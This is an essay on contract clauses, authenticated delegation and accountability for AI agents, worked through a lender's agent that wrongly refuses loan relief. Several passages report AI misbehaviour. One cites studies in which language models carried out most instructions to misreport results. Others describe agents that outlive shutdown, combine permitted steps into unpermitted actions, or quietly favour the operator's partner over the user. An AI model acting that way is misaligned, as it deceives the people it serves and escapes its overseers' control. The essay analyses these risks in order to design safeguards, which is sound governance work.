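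A contract can replace this inquiry into states of mind with a rule about information, for example that whatever reaches the agent through an agreed channel counts as known to the deployer after one business day. If the lender's loan terms contained this rule, the lender would be treated as knowing about the cut in hours within one business day, and could hardly claim that it had relied on the payroll figure innocently. The rule is demanding because an agent may take in thousands of documents, and the deployer would be treated as knowing every line of them. Deployers will probably want to limit it to notices in a set format.

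The clause should not treat the agent's explanation as proof of what it took into account. IMDA notes that a model produces its written reasoning in the same way as its other text, so the reasoning may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

### Sub-agents and liability firebreaks

The lender's agent relied on another company's agent, which may have relied on others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, starts from a chain of separate contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. B must check C's work and answer to A for it, even if C was at fault. B can then try to recover its loss from C.

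In a long chain of agents, no user can reasonably audit an agent several steps away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose liability firebreaks, which are points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability to the user for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since software cannot pay, an agent's acceptance of liability means that its operator has agreed to cover the loss.

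Suppose the verification company's agent is about to use payroll records that are two months old. With a firebreak, either the company guarantees the income figure to the lender, whatever its source, or its agent stops and asks whether the credit manager will accept records that old. The guarantee would give the lender a claim for its whole loss. Stopping to ask might have prevented the refusal, since the manager could have asked the borrower for a recent payslip.

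A firebreak goes further than an ordinary supply contract, in which B may have limited what it owes A. But a guarantee is worth only as much as the company behind it can pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the framework that whoever accepts a task should first place a financial stake in escrow, where a neutral party holds it until the work passes its checks. If an agent pauses to ask too often, people start approving requests without reading them, a problem the paper calls alarm fatigue.

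The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. The lender can reverse a refusal of relief, but by then the borrower may have missed a payment. A sensible rule would require a firebreak whenever income data comes from a source the lender has not approved.

### Who pays when the loss exceeds the cap

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, often including claims by outsiders. A cap limits the total a party has to pay. Together they can matter more than the rest of the clause, because a provider may accept responsibility for an error and still pay very little.

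Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that under many technology agreements the customer bears the risk of an agent's actions, even if it configured the agent correctly. Suppliers typically offer the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. tianpan.co's *The Indemnification Gap* (2026), an engineer's blog post, calls capping liability at the subscription fee "a risk transfer to you".

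Suppose the lender pays its provider $120,000 a year and the verification company $30,000. For six months the agent relies on outdated payroll figures and wrongly refuses 1,500 borrowers. The lender pays them an average of $1,200 each in refunds and compensation, or $1.8 million in total, and spends another $200,000 rechecking files, so it loses $2 million. Assume both suppliers broke their contracts, the provider because its agent never checked the date of the figures and the verification company because it supplied outdated ones. The table shows who bears the loss under four sets of terms.

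| Terms | Provider pays | Verification company pays | Lender bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both suppliers validly disclaim all liability | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Each supplier's liability has a cap of one year's fees | $120,000 | $30,000 | $1,850,000 |
| The provider's cap rises to five years' fees | $600,000 | $30,000 | $1,370,000 |
| The provider gives an uncapped indemnity for payments to borrowers, with one-year caps on everything else | $1,920,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

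With caps of one year's fees, the lender bears 92.5% of the loss. Even if an expert concluded that the provider was mostly to blame, the provider would pay only 6%. The uncapped indemnity reverses the result if the provider has the money or insurance to honour it. A full firebreak would have a similar effect on the verification company, which might have to pay $2 million on a contract worth $30,000 a year. It would probably charge far more, buy insurance, or have its agent stop and ask.

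An indemnity can also run from the customer to the supplier. According to PromptArmor, the software company Docker disclaims liability for its agents' actions, whether or not anyone authorised or foresaw them, and requires customers to indemnify it against third-party claims over those actions. If the lender had accepted a term like this and borrowers sued the provider, the lender could have to cover that claim as well as its own loss. An indemnity from the provider may also be too narrow. *Launching the Agentic MSA*, from git.law, recommends that providers indemnify customers against claims that an agent's output infringes intellectual property. That indemnity would not help a lender that had wrongly refused relief.

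As IMDA's paper explains, contract damages normally cover only losses within the parties' reasonable contemplation. A well-drafted clause would name the losses the parties expect, including compensation to borrowers and the cost of rechecking files. Listing them makes it harder to argue later that nobody had them in mind. The lawyers and officials IMDA consulted worried that every company in the chain would use disclaimers to pass the risk on until it reached the end user. Some countries limit such disclaimers by statute, as Singapore does in its Unfair Contract Terms Act.

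Other duties, which English law calls non-delegable, remain with a company even after it gives the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expanded its analysis of these duties in its final statement on AI harms. If the lender owed borrowers a non-delegable duty, it could ask the provider for reimbursement but could not make the provider answer to the borrowers in its place.

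### The named person

The last part of the clause identifies an accountable person. In a contract between two companies, the lender can promise to name someone, such as its credit manager, and keep the role filled. But the contract does not bind the credit manager personally, because she is not a party to it. Her duty to answer for the agent has to come from her employment contract or from regulation. In practice she would have to explain what went wrong and correct it, and the lender would pay the compensation.

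Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe such a role in more detail. Their "responsibility anchor" is a person or an established organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject residual risk (the risk that remains after all the checks). They developed the idea for software changes and present the framework as a theory that still needs testing. An agent can write a change and gather evidence that it is safe, but only the anchor can accept the remaining risk. If the lender went from one agent to twenty, the credit manager could remain the anchor for all of them.

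Some decisions need several anchors. If *K* is the set of anchors whose acceptance a change *x* requires, the organisation has accepted the change only if every anchor in *K* has:

Accept(x) = Accept₁(x) ∧ Accept₂(x) ∧ … ∧ Acceptₙ(x)

Suppose the lender wants to raise its agent's limit from $10,000 to $15,000, and its rules require approval from both the credit manager and the head of compliance. If the manager has approved the change and the head of compliance has not yet decided, the change is pending. If the compliance post is vacant and nobody validly holds its authority, the lender cannot validly accept the change, however many other people approve it.

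Wang and Liu would identify the actual anchor by comparing the organisation's formal rules, its technical permissions and what people do in practice. A system administrator may be able to raise the agent's limit without having authority to accept the credit risk. Or the formal rules may name the credit manager while, in practice, a product team changes the settings without ever asking her. Wang and Liu treat the route to acceptance as invalid until the organisation resolves such a conflict. An imputation clause can adopt the same test by requiring the deployer to confirm that the named person can actually stop the agent or narrow its mandate.

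### The moral crumple zone

A clause that names the credit manager could leave her to take the blame when the agent fails, even if she had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long delegation chains may include human experts merely to absorb liability.

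Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people tend to blame the human in a human-AI team. They ran four experiments about bank loans that had gone wrong. Participants considered a team of two humans or of one human and one AI system, doing identical work, with nothing to show which member was at fault. In one experiment, 602 observers rated a human's responsibility for a serious failure at 65.6 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system and 51.4 when the teammate was human. In another, 302 participants imagined being on the team, and they accepted more of the blame when working with AI (47.8 against 40.8). These results are best explained by people seeing AI as having less autonomy than a human colleague.

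The studies used imagined cases, and the researchers did not preregister them. By contrast, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an earlier exploratory study, suggests that people who delegate a task to an artificial agent may be judged more leniently after a bad outcome than people who delegate to a human. The findings are compatible if the person who delegates the work benefits from distance while the person working beside the machine takes the blame. At the lender, that would favour the executive who bought the agent over the employee who checks its output.

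The best reply to Elish's objection is to hold people accountable only for what they had the authority, time and information to do. Suppose an agent decides 800 requests a day and a manager has one hour to review them. She has 4.5 seconds per case, so it would be unfair to hold her accountable for every refusal. She could be accountable for the limits she set, her response to warnings, and a sample of 40 cases, which she could review for 90 seconds each. Whether people review such cases well is a separate problem.

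The clause should say what the named person answers for, which powers she holds and what records she receives. If she asks for the age of the payroll data and the lender refuses to provide it, responsibility for relying on that data should move to whoever refused. If nobody in the organisation has enough control to answer for a decision, the organisation should answer for it alone or stop letting the agent make it. This approach depends on honest drafting, because the lender writes the manager's job description and could credit her with powers she has never been able to use.

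### Deniability through vague instructions

A manager may also escape blame too easily. She could tell the agent to "keep deferrals low" and later say that she never asked it to refuse people who qualified.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether vague instructions encourage cheating. In the first of its four main studies, 597 people each saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data for the program to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

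About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose example data and 15% of those who used the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which could exaggerate the dishonesty of those who used it, but the main findings also held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports.

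Companies usually instruct agents in ordinary language rather than with a dial. When 390 participants in the third study wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with written rules. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common in instructions to machines than in instructions to humans. In a fourth study, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare 82.9% of income and humans to declare 85.0%.

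The larger difference was in obedience. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models tested carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban at the end of the user's instructions: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". General reminders about fairness worked less well. The obedience rates may not apply to current agents, because the stakes were tiny and models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old. The findings about how people behave when they can be vague do not depend on the language models, because the first two studies used simple programs instead.

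These findings give the lender a reason to put specific prohibitions in the mandate, such as a ban on refusing relief on the basis of payroll data more than 30 days old. The mandate should also record, under the manager's name, any target she gives the agent, such as "keep deferrals low". Specific rules will not stop everyone, since about a quarter of the people who had to write out each rule still chose to cheat. But an imputation clause makes vagueness much less useful to the organisation. If every action under the agent's credentials counts as the lender's, the borrower can attribute the refusal to the lender without showing that anyone intended it.

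## Can every action be traced to a human who had authority to delegate it?

An imputation clause can make the lender answer for everything its agent does, even if nobody knows how the agent got its powers. A stricter requirement is that each action be traceable to a human who had authority to delegate it. Whether an action meets this requirement depends on the records and on what the people who granted the agent's powers had authority to do.

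### A chain of scopes

An action is traceable in this sense if four conditions hold:

- A record exists of every grant, from human to agent and from each agent to the next.
- Every grant was in force when the agent acted.
- Every grant covers the action.
- The human held the authority that he or she passed on.

Let A be the human's own authority, S₁ the scope granted to the first agent, S₂ the scope that agent grants to a second, and so on to Sₙ, the scope of the agent that performs action x. The last two conditions then become a single line:

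x ∈ Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ A

Each scope lies inside the one before it, so an action within the last scope is within every scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a similar chain and calculates each new scope as the overlap between what the delegator may do and what the recipient's role allows. The lender's agent may decide relief requests and look up applicants' incomes. If the verification company's agent has a role that covers looking up incomes and credit histories, the overlap is income lookups, so that agent may not look up credit histories for this task or decide relief requests.

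In *Mandato* (2026), a system of digitally signed mandates, a sub-mandate must also keep all the parent's conditions, stay within the parent's dates, and not weaken human oversight. For example, if the parent mandate requires a human to confirm an action, no sub-mandate can make that action automatic. Authority for an action therefore depends on every mandate in the chain, not just the last one.

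*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if every grant narrows the one before and a checkpoint verifies every step, no agent in the chain can do anything outside the original grant. The proof is short because a subset of a subset is a subset. The theorem takes the original grant as given, so it cannot establish whether the human had the right to make it (S₁ ⊆ A).

Two actions by the lender's agent show why this matters. The agent refused the borrower's request to defer $6,000. Suppose the credit manager later tries to clear a backlog by setting the agent's limit at $15,000, although the board authorised her to decide requests only up to $10,000. The agent then grants another borrower a $12,000 deferral.

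| Condition | Refusing to defer $6,000 | Granting a $12,000 deferral |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every grant exists | Yes | Yes |
| Every grant was in force | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's mandate covers the action | Yes, the limit is $10,000 | Yes, the limit is now $15,000 |
| The human held the authority she passed on | Yes, up to $10,000 | No, the board stopped at $10,000 |

The refusal passes even though it relied on a wrong income figure, because the requirement is about authority, not accuracy. The deferral fails, but software that compares the action with the mandate would not detect a problem.

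The payroll lookup behind the refusal needs permission from the employer or the borrower, as well as the credit manager's consent to outside services. The lender cannot delegate a right to see an employer's payroll records if it has no such right itself. An action that crosses company boundaries may therefore need two chains of delegation, each starting with a different human.

### How authenticated delegation works

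South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose creating these records with login technology that most websites already use. One component is OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's flight bookings without learning their airline password. Another is OpenID Connect, which adds an identity provider, a service such as Google that confirms who the user is. A company can run its own. At the lender, the process would go as follows:

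1. The credit manager logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed digital record of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and, if useful, details of its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It contains the agent's scope and an expiry time or an address where others can check whether she has revoked it.
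4. When the agent tries to change a loan record, the loan system checks the tokens and the scope before it allows the change.
5. The loan system logs the action together with the authority for it.

The manager signs the token with a secret key that only the manager should hold. Anyone can check the signature, and the check would fail if someone changed the limit in the signed token from $10,000 to $15,000. The manager could still sign a token with the wrong limit.

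Writing the scope of a delegation is harder than signing it, because people prefer to give instructions in plain language, and a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into precise rules, which the user then reviews. If a user allows access to one project's files but not its financial folders, the rules would list the folders by name. Users may miss errors in the translation, especially in a long set of rules. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits to resources, such as files and databases, because ordinary software can enforce these even if someone tricks the model. The lender could easily restrict which loan files its agent opens, but it would have much more trouble turning "grant relief where the hardship is genuine" into an access rule.

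When one agent delegates to another, South and colleagues propose that the second agent return a structured statement of the permissions it has inferred, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset. The first agent or the user approves the statement, and the system logs it. *Overlaying Governance* notes that OAuth, the underlying technology, was not designed for repeated delegation, which requires several nested tokens whose contents stay fixed once issued. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the transitive delegation problem, in which the final action has a valid login but is no longer tied to what the human authorised. For example, an agent that only has to summarise documents might inherit the power to edit them.

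### Expiry, depth, revocation and joint approval

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with the last grant and works back to the first. At each step it checks whether the signature is valid, whether the grant is narrower than its parent, and whether anyone has revoked it. If any grant fails a check, the whole chain is invalid. A technical report cited in *Access Control for Agentic AI* measured verification at about 0.22 milliseconds per link in tests on 5,400 generated chains, so a chain of four grants would take less than a millisecond.

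A limit on depth stops agents from delegating indefinitely. AGENTCAP requires a rule with a maximum depth for each pair of agent types that may delegate to each other. *Bounded Agents* combines a depth limit with limits on total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains and computing cost. These limits can only be lowered along the delegation chain.

A revocation takes effect only when the agent next checks for it. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), how often an agent checks depends on the tool's risk. If the lender's agent makes ten decisions a minute and checks every five minutes, it could make 50 decisions after the manager withdraws its mandate. Checking before each action would reduce that to zero. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that a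 revocation must interrupt work already under way. They also warn that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that created them.

A grant can also outlast the circumstances that justified it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a credential that nobody has revoked although something has gone wrong further up the chain. The lender might want its credit manager's agents to stop if it suspends her on suspicion of fraud, but to carry on if she retires. The mandate should settle this in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has each link record what the grantor could do at the time of the grant. An auditor can then check the manager's authority after she has left, when her current permissions would no longer show it.

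Requiring several people to approve a grant guards against mistakes like the $15,000 limit. The lender's rules already require the head of compliance to approve an increase, and its software could refuse to activate the new mandate without that second signature. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend applying to agents the familiar rule that whoever starts a consequential action may not also approve it.

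Agents may draft the rules that govern them. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) let an agent draft a policy, but the draft can reach the publishing system only with a record of human approval. An approver can still miss what a draft does. They tested 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which changed only how the system classified a field. All six changed what the system authorised, but a tool that looked for changes in the policy's text flagged none of them. At the lender, the equivalent would be to relabel two-month-old payroll data as "current" while leaving the ban on old data unchanged.

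### Which agent acted?

Even a complete chain of delegation is useless if nobody can tell which agent used it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways a company can identify the agent at fault but not the responsible human. The agent may use an account that several people share, it may serve several people without recording who each task was for, or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to an owner. They recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, tied to a named owner, and say the technology to do this is already mature.

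Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting proposals from a workshop on infrastructure for agents, note that agents can split into different versions, produce identical copies or merge. They want identifiers that record this ancestry and work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of how it behaves, cryptographic keys, and a delegation from a responsible human. The fingerprint and profile are meant to reveal when someone has swapped the model behind a registered identity. This would be useful to the lender after a provider updates the model, because the credit manager delegated her decisions to an agent running the old one.

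### Signed mandates for payments

Much of the industry's work on signed mandates concerns shopping. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The newer version of AP2 lets an agent buy something while the user is away, such as concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

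AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a linked payment mandate for the money, with a receipt for each. According to the unofficial guide agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, the checkout mandate starts as an "open" mandate that sets the user's limits, and a "closed" mandate then authorises a single final purchase. For example, a user might sign an open mandate for two tickets at no more than $150 each. A closed mandate for two tickets at $140 each would fit those limits, but one for three tickets would clearly exceed them. The specification describes how the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

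Mandates suit payments because software can easily compare a price with a limit, and because the buyer who signs the mandate is usually the person who suffers if the agent goes wrong. In the lender's refusal, by contrast, whether a drop in income justifies relief is a matter of judgement, and the credit manager signed the mandate but the borrower bears the consequences.

Standards are still developing. The FIDO Alliance is working on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework for recording what a user authorised. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework that would give participants in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard have also joined two newer efforts: a group of about two dozen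 firms that wants to standardise authorisation (Adams, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, 2026) and a "Know-Your-Agent" framework with Ant International (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that no single protocol is likely to win.

There is even less agreement outside payments. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares several competing designs for delegation tokens, including an Internet Engineering Task Force draft for recording which human an agent's authority came from. Lee and Lee report that no agreed specification yet governs agent delegation at organisational scale. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the early proposals are based on the same intuitions about preserving and narrowing the chain, but warns against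 treating them as settled consensus. For now, a contract that requires "verifiable delegation" should name the protocol and version it means.

### Permission without authority

A valid credential shows that a system will let an agent act. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols cannot establish the legal authority behind the act, whether anyone validly granted it, or who is legally responsible. In the $12,000 deferral, for example, the agent had a valid credential for something the manager had no right to delegate. Conversely, if the board raises the manager's limit to $20,000 and nobody updates the software, the system will block an action she is entitled to delegate.

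Even if the trace fails, the lender may still be bound, because the borrower who received the $12,000 deferral could rely on apparent authority. South and colleagues expect authenticated delegation to reduce reliance on that doctrine, since outsiders could check an agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. That works if the credential is correct, but a signed credential with the wrong limit could strengthen the appearance of authority.

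Contracts can give these checks legal weight. As South and colleagues explain, the American statute on electronic transactions encourages parties to agree on security procedures. If one party skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the other party may be able to avoid its effects. Suppose the lender's agent orders 20,000 income checks in a night under a token that allows 500. If the contract required the verification company to check the token and the company didn't, the lender would have a good argument for not paying for the 19,500 checks over the limit.

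Long chains of delegation separate the company bound by a contract from the process that acts. Lee and Lee describe an organisation that signs a data-sharing contract while the software handling the data is "three delegation hops away". The contract still binds the organisation, even if the organisation knows little about that software.

SentinelAgent includes a procedure for reconstructing the delegation chain behind any action. Each token contains a digital fingerprint of its parent, so an investigator can follow the tokens back to the first one, and altering any of them breaks the links that follow. The procedure relies on a single service that signs every token, so companies that use different services need a contractual duty instead. Each could promise to keep the signed grants for its own agents and to produce them within, say, five business days of a request.

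### When no single actor caused the outcome

We can know who authorised an agent without knowing who caused the result. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem identifying systems in which no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions at once.

The theorem applies to groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another, where at least one human and one AI agent are in the same feedback loop. Such a loop might form at the lender if the agent recommends decisions, the manager corrects them and the agent adjusts to her corrections straight away.

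Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an AI agent's autonomy. Executive autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Their product is the agent's compound autonomy, so an agent with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 has a compound autonomy of 0.4. The lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops is Λ.

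Responsibility for an outcome then consists of shares, which can go to AI agents as well as humans. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- **Attributability.** Only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability that he, she or it could have assigned to the outcome in advance.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share reaches a set minimum.
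- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem also rests on three assumptions. The first is that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what it does on its own. The second is that those who affect an outcome, and only those, can foresee it to some extent. The third is that the feedback in each loop settles into one stable state.

Under these assumptions, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each depends on choices that the others cannot predict. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's share can be larger than that. In a loop of *k* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *k*(1 − Λ). If this is less than 1, completeness fails. That happens whenever Λ exceeds a threshold, the "accountability horizon":

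Λ* = 1 − 1/*k*

where *k* is the size of the smallest such loop. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

In a made-up example with ten humans and eight trading agents, the smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.621. Each member can bear at most 1 − Λ = 0.379 of the responsibility. The three shares can therefore total up to 1.137, which is enough to assign all of it. If the agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.7, the shares can total at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better audits do not change this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. The gap is larger in law because software bears no share. If only one member of the original loop is human, that person can bear at most 37.9%.

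The theorem does not apply to many systems. It does not cover agents, however autonomous, that don't adapt to human reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. Nor does it cover the lender's refusal, because no human saw the case and there were no responses to adapt to. Making the agents less autonomous also avoids the problem, as does assigning responsibility to a group instead of dividing it among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that one human overseer could also be named and assigned all the responsibility. If the overseer had no effect on the outcome, this violates the axioms on causation and foreseeability.

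The foreseeability axiom is the weakest part of the argument. Under it, a speeding driver who runs a 1% risk of a crash could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for it, even if nobody else was involved. No legal system treats careless drivers this way, and the example involves neither AI nor a feedback loop. The claim that responsibility can always be fully divided below the threshold is also doubtful, because the proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which the definitions do not guarantee. Tests on 3,000 artificial systems agreed with the theorem, but as Tibebu and Shemtaga say, these tests check only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured these forms of autonomy in working systems, so the exact threshold deserves little weight.

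The general concern does not depend on the theorem. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the cause of an outcome: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records help in the first two cases. In the third, the agents are jointly the cause.

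Their example of a travel booking comes close to this. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot accurately passes on the request, which names no departure airport. A booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usual, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues use the case to argue for structured forms with required fields, which would have made the agent stop and ask. Without such a form, it is hard to say which agent made the mistake.

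### Does tracing to a grant survive?

Finding the grants of authority behind the booking is much easier. Somebody authorised the chatbot to submit travel requests and somebody authorised the booking agent to spend money, regardless of which agent erred. This is also true above the accountability horizon, because the theorem limits how we can assign responsibility based on causation and foresight, while a chain of grants depends on records and on the powers of the people who made the grants.

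The theorem also assumes that the agents are already running, so a manager who deployed them and then stayed outside the loop counts as having no effect on its outcomes. In the ordinary sense she clearly did affect them, since the agents could not have acted without the authority she granted. It is reasonable to ask why she granted it, even if nobody can say which later step caused the harm. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance instead of relying on finding a decisive actor afterwards.

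An action involving several agents can still be traced to a grant of authority, but the trace may lead to several people. If agents from three companies produce an outcome together, the grants lead to at least three humans, none of whom authorised the whole outcome. Reid and colleagues consider attribution manageable when one organisation controls every agent, and harder when agents from different organisations interact.

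The more serious weakness is that agents can combine permitted actions into something nobody permitted. The credit manager's limit is $10,000 per loan. If the lender's agent defers $6,000 on a loan in March and another $6,000 on the same loan in June, a check that handles each request separately will pass both, although the total is $12,000. Lee and Lee think this problem probably matters most, because planning agents work by breaking a goal into permitted steps, but their own design does not address it. Running totals like those in *Bounded Agents* catch only the combinations that somebody thought to count. In any other combination, each action can be traced to a human who approved that kind of action but never considered the combination. The mandate should therefore also name someone who answers for the agents' combined behaviour.

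### The privacy cost of complete records

The records that make tracing possible can also be used for surveillance. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles every login can follow an agent, and so its user, from one service to the next. The lender's records would raise a similar problem for borrowers, because a log detailed enough to explain the refusal would contain the borrower's income, working hours and reasons for asking for help. This information might be held at three different companies.

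South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a transaction needs. An agent could prove that its limit covers a $6,000 request without identifying its owner. Hadfield and colleagues propose identifiers that work like licence plates. Other parties see a code that means little to them but that a registry can link to a responsible person. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive details and release them only through due process if the agent caused harm. This protects people from casual tracking, but an injured person may need a lawyer to learn whom to sue, and the registry becomes an attractive target for thieves.

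Companies can also keep records of authority separate from records of cause. An investigator checking authority needs to know who granted what to which agent, for how long and with what limits, and very little of that concerns the borrower. Finding a cause requires the messages, intermediate results and data that the agents used, which contain most of the private information. The lender could keep its signed grants for years and delete the payroll data much sooner, once the time for challenging a decision has passed. Mandato attaches a declared purpose to every log entry, which helps a company check its records against the European rule that personal data collected for one purpose should not serve another.

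## What must people be told, by whom and when?

Companies hold the records that make tracing possible. The borrower sees none of them unless somebody has a duty to show her, and she may not even know that an agent handled her request. Information clauses create such duties. A good clause names a recipient and a deadline, because late information is often useless. For example, if the lender learns about a new model only after it is in use, it can look for damage but can't test the model beforehand.

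### What affected people need

Affected people should receive notice before the decision. A borrower who learns that an agent will check her income against payroll data can send a recent payslip with her request. While the agent is dealing with her, she needs to know it is an agent so she can judge how far to trust its answers. If she is refused, she needs the reasons and a person to contact.

Clinics in Tanzania use software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, mainly because it works where there is no radiologist. According to Brown and Yamoah's *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), nobody tells patients that software classified their X-rays, and patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home untreated. The paper uses published studies and deployment guides but no data from patients, so it cannot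 show how many knew that software had read their X-rays.

An agent can harm people who never used it. If an airline's agent cancels a booking for two travellers at the request of one, the other may find out at the airport. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that such a person may need only four facts: which action affected them, what authority the organisation claims for it, who is responsible, and how to get the action corrected. They also want each action to have an identifier that anyone affected can quote, so staff can find the record.

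The researchers looked for such arrangements in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and get it reviewed, and that was a paper on the general design of contestable AI, not on a working agent. By contrast, 40 clearly described the tools agents use to act, and 37 clearly described the records agents leave. One person did most of the classification, the researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, and there is little reason for a research paper to describe a complaints procedure. The counts therefore reflect what the public can find out about agents, and companies may have procedures they do not publish.

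### What the deployer and the principal need

To give the borrower reasons, the lender needs logs from the provider, notice of changes, and prompt reports of incidents, including those at other customers. Suppose the provider learns that another lender's agent has been relying on outdated payroll data and takes 15 working days to report it. If the first lender's agent wrongly refuses 40 borrowers each working day for the same reason, the delay adds 600 wrong refusals.

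Companies that use agents appear to want such information. Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), and 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. In ten interviews, practitioners asked for an inventory of agents and a card for each one, listing its owner, its level of autonomy, and the tools and agents it connects to. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company that stands to gain from demand for these records. The card is written for people inside the company, and a borrower would learn little from it.

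Providers publish much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight safety-related entries for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 69 of 104 entries empty. For 25 agents, the developer had published no internal safety results. The researchers did not test the agents themselves. A provider may tell a paying customer more than it tells the public, so a deployer that wants test results should ask for them before it signs a contract.

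The principal needs a regular account of what the agent did. The credit manager would not read a list of 800 decisions a day, and is better served by a short report of exceptions, such as refusals based on old data or calls to an outside service the agent had not used before.

She also needs to know about conflicts of interest, which rarely show up in results. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and has no reason for suspicion. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai attribute the risk partly to the standing instructions that companies give their agents, which users normally do not see. OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its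 models ranked the instructions of platforms and developers above those of users.

The lender could face the same problem if its provider earned a commission on every income check it sent to the verification company. The agent might keep using that company even if a competitor had fresher data, and nothing in the logs would look wrong.

### A clause for the lender

An information clause for this case could have six terms. The first three belong in the loan terms and the other three in the supply contract.

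1. Before an AI agent decides a request for relief, the lender will tell the borrower that it will do so, what information it will use and where that information comes from.
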